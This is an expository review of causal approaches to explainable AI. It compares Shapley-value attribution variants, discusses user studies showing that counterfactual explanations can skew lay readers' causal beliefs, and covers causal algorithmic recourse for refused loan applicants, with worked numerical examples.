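Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal averaging on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers someone types into the program. In the real world, a house move may cause missed bills, or missed bills may cause a house move. Inside the computer, the inputs affect the output but not each other, so anyone can change one entry without changing the rest. Intervening on the entries therefore leads to marginal averages, and requires only the causal knowledge that a program's inputs cause its output.

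Their paper was a response to SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular. In theory, SHAP uses conditional averages, but these are hard to compute, so the software approximated them with marginal ones. Other researchers then tried to make the approximation more accurate. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages were the right choice all along. With conditional averages, an input that the model ignores can receive a share, as the house move does in the example. This doesn't violate Shapley's condition that an input that changes nothing gets nothing, because the condition applies to v, and the house move changes the conditional v even though it never changes f.

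They also compared the two versions on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of people's movements, using linear models. They took a feature's correct share to be its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. Marginal averaging came much closer to the correct shares. This was almost inevitable, because Chen and colleagues derive exactly that formula as the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The experiment shows how much conditional shares differ from a faithful account of a linear model, but it doesn't show that people need such an account.

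The formula for marginal Shapley values suits the law. The commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons for a refusal, including picking the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For a scorecard that adds up points, this method ranks the factors in the same order as marginal Shapley values do.

Critics of marginal averaging object that it tests the model on people who could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from American census records, where random filling can combine the marital status "never married" with the family role "husband". The training data contained no such person, so the model's output for one may be meaningless. The explanation is still faithful to the model, which does produce that output, but it may depend on behaviour that will never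 affect a real customer.

Another criticism concerns the purpose of an explanation. Chen and colleagues defend both versions, but consider being true to the model best for most applications of explainable AI. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this takes the model out of the setting in which people use it, and so shows little about its impact on real populations. In the invented example, a regulator may want to know whether customers who have recently moved do worse under the model. The model refuses 80 per cent of them and only 20 per cent of the others. The marginal share of zero does not show this difference, while the conditional share of 0.15 hints at it. Chen and colleagues see a use for conditional shares in checking whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, but concede that a simple analysis of correlations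 can also do this.

These are different questions about the same model, and readers can't tell which one a number addresses if it is labelled only "the Shapley value". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends that any paper reporting Shapley values name the version used. A company that sends these values to customers has at least as much reason to name the version.

### Giving credit to earlier causes

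Frye and colleagues wanted explanations to reflect what people know about cause and effect in the data, without demanding a complete causal graph. They kept conditional averaging but dropped the condition that equally informative features must get equal shares. Their *asymmetric* Shapley values count only some of the orders in which one can reveal the features. In the "distal" version, known causes always come before their effects. If moving house causes missed bills, only the order "move, then bill" counts, and the shares are

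φ₁ = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3

φ₂ = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

The move now gets more credit than the missed bill, although the model does not use the move. If missed bills cause moves instead, the bill comes first and gets the whole 0.5. A "proximate" version reveals effects before their causes. If moves cause missed bills, this version would give the missed bill 0.5 and the move nothing, so people who agree on the graph can still arrive at different shares.

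The researchers tried the distal version on a neural network that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features, such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small share under the ordinary method but the largest share under the asymmetric one, which attributed about 3 per cent of the model's accuracy to it. Sex explains enough of the variation in features such as marital status, occupation and working hours to predict income strongly on its own.

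They used the reverse order to look for discrimination in invented university admissions. In one dataset, the university admitted 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In a second dataset, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals by other men, and the figures were 64 and 36 per cent. Ordinary Shapley values gave gender a share in both datasets, so they did not distinguish the two. When the researchers revealed the department before gender, gender's share vanished in the first dataset but not in the second.

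That success depended on knowing that the choice of department was a legitimate route from gender to admission. This is partly a moral judgement, which neither the data nor a causal graph supplies. Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal assumptions would cancel the benefits of their method, and they ask users to have a domain expert verify those assumptions.

A different difficulty led Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, to propose causal averaging. Suppose that losing a job makes people both move house and miss bills, and that neither of these affects the other. The asymmetric method has no reason to put either one first, so it falls back on the ordinary conditional shares and gives the move 0.15. But making a person move would not change her bills, so causal averaging gives the move nothing. In the invented example the four methods produce the following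 shares, with the house move first and the missed bill second:

| Method | Moving causes missed bills | Missed bills cause moving | Job loss causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.15 and 0.35 | 0.15 and 0.35 | 0.15 and 0.35 |
| Asymmetric (distal) | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.15 and 0.35 |
| Causal | 0.15 and 0.35 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |

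Heskes and colleagues found another weakness in the asymmetric method. They took a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a share of one quarter. If the user declares that the first input comes before the second in the causal order, the asymmetric shares change to zero and one half, even if the first has no effect on the second, while the causal shares stay the same.

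Causal shares can also be split into a direct part, which comes from feeding the feature's value to the model, and an indirect part, which comes from the feature's influence on other inputs. If moving causes missed bills, the whole 0.15 for the house move is indirect. A company could then tell the customer that the model did not use her move, but that moving may have contributed to the missed bill, which the model did use. The first claim accurately describes the model, but the second is about the world, so the company would need evidence from outside the model to support it.

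To show the method on real data, the researchers trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December, with nearly the same temperature (about 13°C) and predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. That temperature is low for October and high for December. Marginal shares attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric shares gave most of the credit to the season, and causal shares divided it between season and temperature. To get the causal shares, the researchers supplied only a rough causal order, in which the season affects the weather, and a judgement about whether features at the same point in that order share a hidden cause or influence each other.

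Heskes and colleagues consider the causal explanation the most natural, citing psychological research which holds that people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. But nobody knows how to divide the credit for a day's bicycle rentals correctly, so the example cannot show that one method is more accurate than another. Heskes and colleagues call for studies with users.

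### When the outcome causes the inputs

Causal Shapley values use knowledge about the world, but they still divide up the model's output. *do-Shapley values*, another variant, divide up the real outcome, such as whether the customer pays. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) explains that causal Shapley values use E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], while do-Shapley values use E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], where Y is the real outcome. If a credit model relies on a factor that has no effect on payment, the factor can have a large causal Shapley value, but its do-Shapley value is zero. The same paper proposes DAG-SHAP, which gives a share to each arrow in the causal graph and then credits each feature with the shares of all arrows that leave it.

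In medical diagnosis the arrows often run the other way, because the disease that the model predicts causes the test results that it uses as inputs. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified model the reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is random variation. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, and it has no connection with what they ate that morning.

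If the patient ate no carbohydrate, a reading of 125 is expected for someone with diabetes, and under the model's assumptions the chance of diabetes is above 99 per cent. If C was 100, the same reading is expected for a healthy person, and the chance is below 0.1 per cent. So among patients with the same reading, a larger breakfast goes with a lower chance of diabetes. Conditional Shapley values, which here divide up the best possible prediction of Y, therefore give a large breakfast a negative share. A reader could conclude that one heavy breakfast protects against diabetes.

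The glucose reading is a *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Two causes that are unrelated in the whole population become correlated among people with the same value of their common effect. Taking a confounder into account removes a misleading correlation, whereas taking a collider into account creates one. Martin and Haufe avoid it by setting the other features instead of observing them. They measure the importance of feature j, given a set S of other features, as

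E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and average these differences with Shapley's weights. Setting the glucose reading by hand breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast no longer reveals anything about the disease and gets a share of zero. The glucose reading keeps its large share.

Whether the original negative share was an error depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the model or the causes of diabetes. A diagnostic model that includes the breakfast as an input should lower its estimate of the patient's risk because of it, and an explanation that reports this is faithful to the model. The explanation becomes false only when someone reads it as a statement about what causes diabetes. Martin and Haufe calculate that Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values also give breakfast a negative share, as expected of a method that explains the model. do-Shapley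 values give no share to any feature, because neither breakfast nor the glucose reading causes diabetes. That is true but useless to a doctor who wants to know which test result to look at.

The new values are not a guide to treatment either, because they use the observed value of the feature under study. They therefore still include correlations that arise when the outcome causes the feature or the two share a cause. A drug that lowered the glucose reading would not remove the diabetes that had raised it, however large glucose's share of the score.

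Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 randomly generated linear causal models with eight features each. They measured how much one feature's importance changed when they took a second feature into account. When the second feature was mostly a collider, the first feature's importance often changed a lot if they observed the second, but stayed the same if they set it. In a simulated diabetes dataset, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, and the new values reversed this. The researchers also used real measurements of eight proteins to predict one protein from the other seven. One of the seven, PKC, has a slight positive association with the target when considered alone. The ordinary method gave PKC mixed or negative shares, while the new method preserved its positive association.

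The protein result is weaker evidence than the simulations because its benchmark is each protein's individual association with the target. Martin and Haufe point out that such associations are not enough, since some features matter only in combination. The method also becomes slow as features are added, because it must fit two models for each feature and each set of other features. It assumes that the user knows the causal graph and that there are no hidden confounders.

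### Where the graph comes from

Some recent methods try to build the causal graph so that the user doesn't have to draw it. *Causal SHAP* (2025) first runs the PC algorithm, which infers arrows from the pattern of correlations in the data. It then uses the graph to simulate interventions and adjusts each feature's share according to the strength of the causal paths from that feature to the target. This could not work with only the two features in the phone example, because the records are identical whether moving causes missed bills or missed bills cause moving. More features can make some directions detectable, but often not all of them, and an arrow that the algorithm gets wrong will change the explanation with no visible sign of error.

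Martin and Haufe learned the graphs for their 3,000 simulated models from data alone. They used an algorithm designed for linear equations with random variation that is not normally distributed, and they had generated their data from such equations. For the proteins, they used an already known graph.

Tests of causal attributions also need cases where the right answer is known. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) creates such cases to test its extension of *integrated gradients*, a method that adds up how steeply the output changes as the inputs move from a baseline to their actual values. The extension makes credit follow the paths of a causal graph. The benchmark generates random causal models with between 100 and 1,000 features, repeating the process five times for each size, and checks whether a method ranks the features in the same order as their true effects. This can expose a bad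 formula, which the bicycle example could not. But in the main benchmark the method receives the causal model's true equations, so that errors in estimating them don't affect the test of the formula. A credit-rating company would have to estimate those equations from its own records, and would have no list of true effects to check the result against.

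## How readers take counterfactual explanations

A customer like CK might take a faithful counterfactual explanation of her credit score as a fact about borrowers. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people make this kind of inference.

### Tom's office plant

The researchers recruited 93 native English speakers in the UK and Ireland through an online panel and asked them to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Each participant considered nine factors. Education and working in the public or private sector plausibly affect pay, while owning an office plant or a smart watch probably doesn't. Expensive clothes and a rented penthouse are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one. The other factors were sleep, expensive haircuts and frequent skiing.

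A control group of 30 people read only that factors like these are related to salary. A prediction group of 31 read that an AI system had used the factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000 a year, a figure close to the British median. An explanation group of 32 read the same prediction and a counterfactual explanation for each factor. For example, if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of £30,000 or more.

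Everyone then answered three questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. The "expectation" question asked whether employees with the factor would have higher salaries, which measures belief in a correlation. Another asked how confident they were in that answer. The "action" question asked whether they would recommend that Tom adopt the factor to try to raise his salary, assuming he had the resources, which measures belief in a cause. Someone who thinks that penthouse tenants earn more, but that renting a penthouse would not raise Tom's pay, should give a high expectation rating and a low action rating.

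The explanation group gave higher action ratings than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons), while the prediction and control groups did not differ detectably (p = 0.74). Expectation ratings were higher in both groups that had heard of the AI system than in the control group, but the counterfactual explanations did not raise them detectably further (p = 0.36). The explanations therefore changed people's advice to Tom more clearly than their beliefs about how well the factors predicted pay. Ratings for education and sector hardly changed, perhaps because the control group already rated them highly.

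The effect was small, with the group people were in accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in their answers (η² = 0.03). Tešić and Hahn judged their first experiment too small for an effect of this size and ran a second with 271 people. Among those who saw no warning, the explanation group again gave the highest action ratings.

The explanation group knew that each factor could change the prediction by itself, whereas the prediction group did not know how much any factor mattered. Someone in the explanation group who trusted the system might reasonably conclude that office plants are a stronger sign of a high salary than they had thought, and then consider it more likely that plants help. If participants reasoned this way, expectation ratings should have risen too. Neither experiment detected such a rise, although with 30 to 45 people per group, they could have missed a small one.

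### Why the sentence sounds causal

People often use counterfactual statements to express causes, and they judge causes by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Tešić and Hahn cite an earlier experiment about a runner with a sprained ankle. She takes a painkiller that causes fatigue, and she loses her race. People hold the painkiller more responsible for the loss if she could have taken one that doesn't cause fatigue than if the alternative would also have tired her.

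The sentence about Tom's office plant has the same form as "if she had taken the other painkiller, she would have won". A reader who takes it as advice treats a changed entry in Tom's file as if Tom had bought a plant, and a changed prediction as if his salary had changed, but the explanation supports neither assumption.

Some research on counterfactual explanations has encouraged this reading. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reviewed methods that generate counterfactual explanations for any type of model. Researchers had presented counterfactuals as a way to give people a causal understanding of a decision, but the review concluded that current methods had no basis in a formal theory of causation and could not provide that understanding. Companies also offer counterfactual explanations as recourse, and readers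 who are expected to act on an explanation have good reason to assume that it describes what will happen if they do.

### What a warning changes

In the second experiment, half of each group also read a note about correlation and causation. The version for people who saw the AI system's predictions said that "AI systems learn correlations in data" and that the factors did not necessarily cause higher salaries. The explanation group's version added that the explanations also described correlations the system had found, not the actual causes of higher pay. The note was on its own page, and participants saw a reminder before answering the questions.

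The note lowered the explanation group's action ratings (p = 0.01), to a level not detectably different from the prediction group's. It had no detectable effect on their expectation ratings. People apparently still believed that the factors predicted salary but were less willing to recommend them to Tom, which is what an accurate warning should achieve.

The note did not bring people's action ratings back to where they would have been without the AI system. In the pairwise comparisons in the appendix to the preprint of *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, the explanation group's ratings stayed above those of both control groups even with the note (p < 0.001 and p = 0.002). Hearing about the system and its prediction had also raised action ratings in this larger experiment, and the note made no detectable difference to people who had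 heard only this information (p = 0.39). The note offset the effect of the counterfactual sentences, but some of the system's influence on people's causal beliefs remained.

Participants also saw the warning under favourable conditions. It was displayed prominently and more than once, and sessions averaged under nine minutes. A lender might print a similar sentence once, at the bottom of a letter that the customer rereads weeks later. The experiment does not show whether the warning would still work in that setting, or how people would respond if their own money were at stake.

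### Satisfaction, accuracy and reliance

Most user studies of counterfactual explanations examine whether people like them or can use them to understand the system. Liking and understanding do not always go together. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes one earlier study in which counterfactual explanations raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions. In another, by Wang and Yin, people understood the AI system's decisions better but did not become reliably more confident.

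Researchers often test whether people understand a system by having them predict its decisions. In the four experiments of *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, participants saw a set of cases, each with the system's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful the explanation was. They then predicted the system's decisions in new cases. A high score shows that someone understands the model, but they may still be wrong about the world.

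Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, also measured people's own judgements. They asked 236 participants to estimate house prices using an AI model's predictions. One group got no explanation, and another got importance scores for each feature. A third got ordinary counterfactual explanations, which give a single alternative value for each feature, and a fourth got "interval" counterfactuals, which give a range of values.

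Only the interval group estimated the true prices significantly better than the group without explanations. The differences were not significant for the groups given ordinary counterfactuals (p = 0.079) or importance scores (p = 0.163). When participants later estimated prices without seeing the model's prediction, or guessed what the model would predict, no kind of explanation made a significant difference. In the last part, they could let the model estimate the price or do it themselves. The interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

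Röber and colleagues found no significant differences among the three kinds of explanation, so their data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that interval explanations are clearly superior. Relying on the model was usually sensible in this task, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own. The study gives no reason to expect the same benefit where a model is wrong, and the researchers did not ask participants what they thought would raise the price of a house.

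### Decisions with causal information

If people read correlational explanations as causal, one remedy is to give them real causal information. Experiments on this have had mixed results, even when the information was correct.

In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) gave 337 American adults four multiple-choice questions about type 2 diabetes, managing body weight and saving for retirement. For each question, participants received at random either no extra information or causal information designed to help them find the right answer, presented as a diagram or as a text with the same content. They chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time with no extra information, but significantly less often with the text (53.5 per cent) or the diagram (50.1 per cent).

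This result confirmed an earlier one in *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020), whose first experiment had 1,800 participants. People use causal models well when a subject is new to them, such as an invented machine. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that on familiar subjects, people try to combine the information with what they already believe. Their participants considered side effects, personal preferences and how hard a change would be to keep up. Participants given a diagram were more likely to be right if they relied only on the information provided, while those given a text were less likely to be right if their beliefs partly matched it.

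The scores also depend on the researchers' causal judgements. In one question, Robert, whose mother has diabetes, wants to reduce his own risk, and the answer scored as correct is to take medication for his high blood pressure. The paper's reason is that high blood pressure puts him at risk. That alone does not establish that lowering it would help, since the same could be said of a marker that does not cause diabetes. The study was exploratory, and its participants made choices for imaginary people.

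*Less is more* (Kleinberg and Marsh, 2023) tested how the amount of causal information affects decisions. It compared a full causal diagram about body weight, small diagrams showing only the paths relevant to each question, and no diagram. According to Kleinberg and colleagues' summary of the results, the small diagrams improved decisions and the extra information made them worse.

Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, argues that such studies gave causal diagrams little chance to help, because most of the wrong answers were obviously bad. She chose a subject her 47 participants knew nothing about, trimming horses' hooves, and asked them all to rate six treatments for each of five problems, such as an infected crack. One treatment addressed only the symptom, for instance by disinfecting the crack. Three corrected the hoof distortion that had caused the problem, although one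 of these had a side effect participants could not know about. Another did nothing, and the last made things worse.

The amount of causal information varied from problem to problem. The table shows how many of the 47 participants chose each type of treatment as the best. The counts for the three types that dealt with the underlying cause are added together.

| Information about each treatment | Symptom only | Underlying cause | Useless or harmful |
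|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 17 | 5 |
| Whether it helps or harms | 18 | 29 | 0 |
| Also the key mechanism | 22 | 25 | 0 |
| Every step of the mechanism | 22 | 25 | 0 |
| Every step, plus other influences | 22 | 25 | 0 |

Knowing whether a treatment helped or harmed was enough to stop people from choosing useless or harmful ones. Further detail did not make them less likely to treat the symptom, even though this left the cause in place and the problem would soon return. It did help them see the value of one treatment that acted early in the causal chain, on a different part of the hoof. Two people chose that treatment with no information, and 11 chose it with the most.

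Müller offers several explanations for the appeal of treating symptoms. Disinfecting an infected crack resembles the problem more closely than trimming a wall of the hoof does, and its effect may seem more certain because it is only one step away. Some participants said they deliberately picked the treatment with the shortest causal chain. Others may have thought that disinfection was necessary whatever else was done, which would make their choice less of a mistake. Müller doubts that experts would share the preference, but she did not test any.

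Wording may also matter. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) compared two ways of explaining a causal graph to 240 people. One text described the variables and arrows directly, and the other told a story based on the same causal facts. Answers were modestly more accurate with the story, most clearly on questions about which variables to adjust for when estimating a total effect. The questions tested understanding of the graph, so the result does not show that stories lead to better decisions.

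### Professionals and real outcomes

Doctors and caseworkers know far more about their subjects than these participants did, but that knowledge could also make them more likely to interpret an explanation causally. *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from CHAI, a British research group on causality in healthcare AI, gives the example of a system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, with an explanation that lists low blood pressure as the main factor. A doctor will naturally conclude that sepsis has made the patient's blood pressure fall. That may be true, but the explanation only shows that the model used the blood pressure reading. CHAI expects practitioners to handle this distinction once they understand the danger, but offers no experiment to support this.

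*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of professionals making real decisions. Counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union judged whether newly registered people would still be out of work a year later. From October 2019 to June 2020, a model gave them a risk rating, which they could accept or change. At three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six features that had contributed most to the rating, according to Shapley values. At three others, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and the risk score behind it. The researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed.

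The model treated a university degree as a sign of higher risk, while the counsellors tended to think that a degree lowered it. Both could have been right, because a degree may help people find work even if the graduates who registered at this service were unemployed for longer than others, perhaps for reasons unrelated to their education. An explanation that lists the degree is faithful to the model whether or not degrees help people find work, but a counsellor who takes it as a claim about the effect of a degree will think it absurd.

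Wan and colleagues analysed 5,728 cases the model had rated high risk. When the explanation did not mention a degree, counsellors who saw explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who did not. When the explanation mentioned a degree, the gap was 10.4 points wider. Most of this extra loss in accuracy came from cases where counsellors overruled the model. The researchers suggest that the surprising feature drew attention away from other relevant facts about the person.

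With only three job centres on each side, other differences between the centres could explain some of the overall gap, but they are less likely to explain why it widened when a degree was on the list. The experiment used feature attributions, so it does not show how professionals would respond to counterfactual explanations. It also does not show whether they would learn from longer use, because the service did not tell counsellors which of their judgements turned out to be correct. Wan and colleagues recommend giving them that feedback, though in this job it takes a year to find out whether a judgement was correct.

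## A refused loan: advice that accounts for causal effects

A rejected loan applicant has a stronger motive than Tom's advisers to treat a counterfactual explanation as advice, because she still wants the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) encouraged this use in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result. In their example, a bank refused an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have given her the loan if she had earned £45,000.

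### The nearest accepted profile

The method leaves the model as it is and searches for the profile closest to the applicant's own that would get the output she wants. It solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's profile, x′ the altered profile, f(x′) the model's output for it, and y′ the desired output. The squared term penalises outputs far from y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. In practice, a program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

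The result depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, favours profiles that change only a few features, which are easier to explain in a letter.

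They tested the method on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. One Black student's predicted grade was below average. According to the explanation, it would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and been white. The student could not follow that as advice, but it would help them contest the decision, because it shows that the prediction depends on race.

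The definition of a counterfactual explanation includes the condition that "all other variables had remained constant". Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they use no causal model and treat the features as independent. One of their reasons is that people can use the explanations to check their files for errors. This is a good reason when the goal is to find errors, since correcting a mistyped salary does not change anyone's savings. They also argue that an accurate causal model is hard to build and explain to the public, and may be irrelevant. But an applicant who wants a different decision next year has to change her actual salary, and her savings may change with it.

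### From a profile to an action

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate the problem with an invented applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings. The lender accepts people for whom

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

Her total is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 too low. If she changes only one entry on paper, she needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary, so that

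savings = 0.3 × salary + U

where U stands for everything else that affects savings. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to her total directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through her savings, or 2.5 altogether. A rise of $10,000 is therefore enough. It brings her salary to $85,000 and her savings to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

The nearest accepted profile has $5,000 more in savings and the same salary. Karimi and colleagues calculate that reaching it would take about twice as much effort as the $10,000 salary rise. They measure effort by dividing each change by the feature's range, which is narrower for savings than for salaries.

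In this case the ordinary advice would work, although it recommends a larger change than necessary. It can also recommend too small a change, as in an example from *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026). A lender requires income to exceed spending by at least 1 (the units don't matter), and an applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. If her spending stayed the same, she would need another 0.5 of income. But if each extra unit of income leads her to spend α more, the gap grows by only 1 − α per unit, and she needs an extra 0.5/(1 − α). That is 1 if α is 0.5, and 2.5 if α is 0.8. If she spends all her extra income, no increase will get her the loan.

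Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the features named in a counterfactual explanation generally produces the profile it describes only if those features don't affect any others. An applicant could try to keep the others fixed, for instance by not spending any of a pay rise, but that takes extra effort, which the explanation leaves out.

### Searching over actions

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest profile:

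minimise cost(A) subject to h(x′) = accept

A is a set of interventions that the applicant could carry out, such as do(salary = 85,000), h is the lender's decision rule, and x′ is her profile afterwards. Computing x′ takes the same three steps of abduction, action and prediction as the counterfactual for the hospital patient. If the unobserved factors are simply added in each equation, the steps reduce to two rules:

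- if she changes feature i by δᵢ, then x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ
- if she does not, then x′ᵢ = xᵢ + fᵢ(new values of its causes) − fᵢ(old values of its causes)

Here fᵢ is the part of the equation for feature i that depends on its direct causes. One follows the causal graph, applying the rules to causes before their effects. For the applicant's savings, the second rule gives 25,000 + 0.3 × 85,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 28,000. Her U of 2,500 stays the same, so it cancels out.

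The causal graph also helps determine which actions are possible. The applicant cannot change her race, and she can change her credit score only through something else, such as savings. If she borrows from her family to raise her bank balance, the money adds to her usual savings instead of replacing them, so the equation for savings still applies. The search counts any action that changes the lender's decision as a success, whereas *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) distinguishes a further kind of recourse that aims to improve the real outcome.

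Karimi and colleagues also tried the search on a German credit dataset, using age, gender, loan size and repayment period. One model classed a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. The nearest accepted profile differed only in age: the man was 38. The causal search recommended that he wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this took 42 per cent less effort than waiting until he was 38. Across 50 rejected applicants, advice based on the nearest profile required on average 39 per cent more effort than causal advice when the lender used logistic regression, and 65 per cent more when it used a decision tree.

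The researchers calculated these reductions in effort; no applicant followed the advice. They chose the graph, fitted its equations to the data by linear regression, and used them to work out what each action would achieve. If the equations are wrong, some of the easier actions may not work.

### When nobody knows the equations

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that no amount or type of data can remove this danger in general. Guaranteeing that an action will succeed requires knowing the true equations, unless the action affects no other features.

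Two models from Plečko and colleagues show why. As an invented example, let X be 1 if an applicant takes a money-management course and 0 if not. Let W be her credit score, and suppose the lender accepts scores of at least 1. Let U follow a normal distribution around zero, so positive and negative values are equally common. In one world, W = X + U for everybody. In the other, W = U for people who skip the course and W = 1 − U for people who take it. In both worlds, scores average 0 without the course and 1 with it, with the same spread, so even a randomised trial of the course could not tell the two worlds apart.

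An applicant who skipped the course and scored 0.5 must have U = 0.5. With the course, she would score 1.5 in one world, and the lender would accept her. In the other, she would still score 0.5, and the lender would refuse her again.

Karimi and colleagues therefore look for actions that will probably succeed. They offer two methods, both of which require that the causal graph is correct and that there are no hidden confounders.

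One method considers many possible equations at once. It assumes that the unobserved factors are added and normally distributed, and uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical technique that gives more weight to curves that fit the records better. Each curve relating salary to savings implies a different U for the applicant and different savings after a pay rise. Together the curves give a range of possible profiles, and so a range of outputs from the lender's model. If the lender accepts outputs of 0.5 or more, the method picks the cheapest action for which

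average output − γ × standard deviation of the output ≥ 0.5

where γ sets the degree of caution. With γ = 2, an action with an average output of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.04 passes, because 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52. With a standard deviation of 0.08 the result is 0.44, and the action fails.

The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates an action's average effect among people who resemble the applicant in every feature that the action cannot influence. This average is an interventional quantity, not a counterfactual one, so it can be estimated from ordinary records if the graph is right and there are no hidden confounders. But the method ignores some of the information in the applicant's file. In the loan example, she has $2,500 more in savings than is usual for her salary. Average savings at a salary of $85,000 are only $25,500, which is not enough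 for approval. Under this method, the advice would be to aim for a salary of at least $90,000, where average savings are $27,000 and 90,000 + 5 × 27,000 = 225,000.

Karimi and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated loan market with seven features, including income, savings, education and the size of the loan. Because they wrote the simulation's equations themselves, they could check whether each recommended action would succeed. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average size of the recommended changes as a percentage of the features' ranges. The columns are for three types of model the lender might use.

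| Knowledge of the equations | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% (15.8) | 100% (11.0) | 100% (15.2) |
| One linear fit | 19% (15.4) | 80% (11.0) | 94% (15.6) |
| One curved fit | 41% (15.6) | 87% (11.1) | 92% (15.1) |
| Distribution over equations | 100% (18.0) | 100% (11.7) | 100% (16.3) |
| Average among similar people | 94% (23.7) | 95% (12.0) | 100% (17.9) |

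Relying on a single fitted set of equations was risky, because the least demanding action is calculated to bring the applicant just past the threshold, and a small error can leave them short of it. The two cautious methods succeeded far more often with logistic regression, but they required more of applicants.

In simpler simulations with three features, the linear fit succeeded every time when the true equations were linear, but only 54 per cent of the time when they were curved. The distribution over equations succeeded every time in both settings. This method assumes, among other things, that the unobserved factors are added. When that assumption was broken, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time, while the average among similar people succeeded every time. None of these simulations tested the methods with a wrong graph.

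### When the graph is wrong

A lender rarely knows the true causal graph. Karimi and colleagues accept this criticism but reply that it applies to anyone who recommends actions. Advice taken directly from a counterfactual explanation also assumes a graph, one with no arrows between the features, and the lender may not realise it is assuming this.

An empty graph can be better or worse than a mistaken one, depending on the direction of the side effects. Suppose the applicant gets her rise to $85,000, but her savings stay at $25,000 because her rent goes up. Her total is then 210,000 and the lender refuses her again. A rise to $100,000 would have been enough whether or not her savings grew. Ignoring a helpful side effect makes the advice more demanding but safer, while ignoring a harmful one can make the advice useless, as in the example of income and spending.

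The equation for savings may be misleading even if the arrow is correct. It leaves out time. Someone who saves 30 per cent of a $75,000 salary puts aside $22,500 a year, so she could save the missing $5,000 in less than three months without a rise. There may also be a hidden confounder. If wealthy parents help people into well-paid jobs and also give them money, part of the link between salary and savings comes from the parents, and a rise will add less to savings than we would predict from the records.

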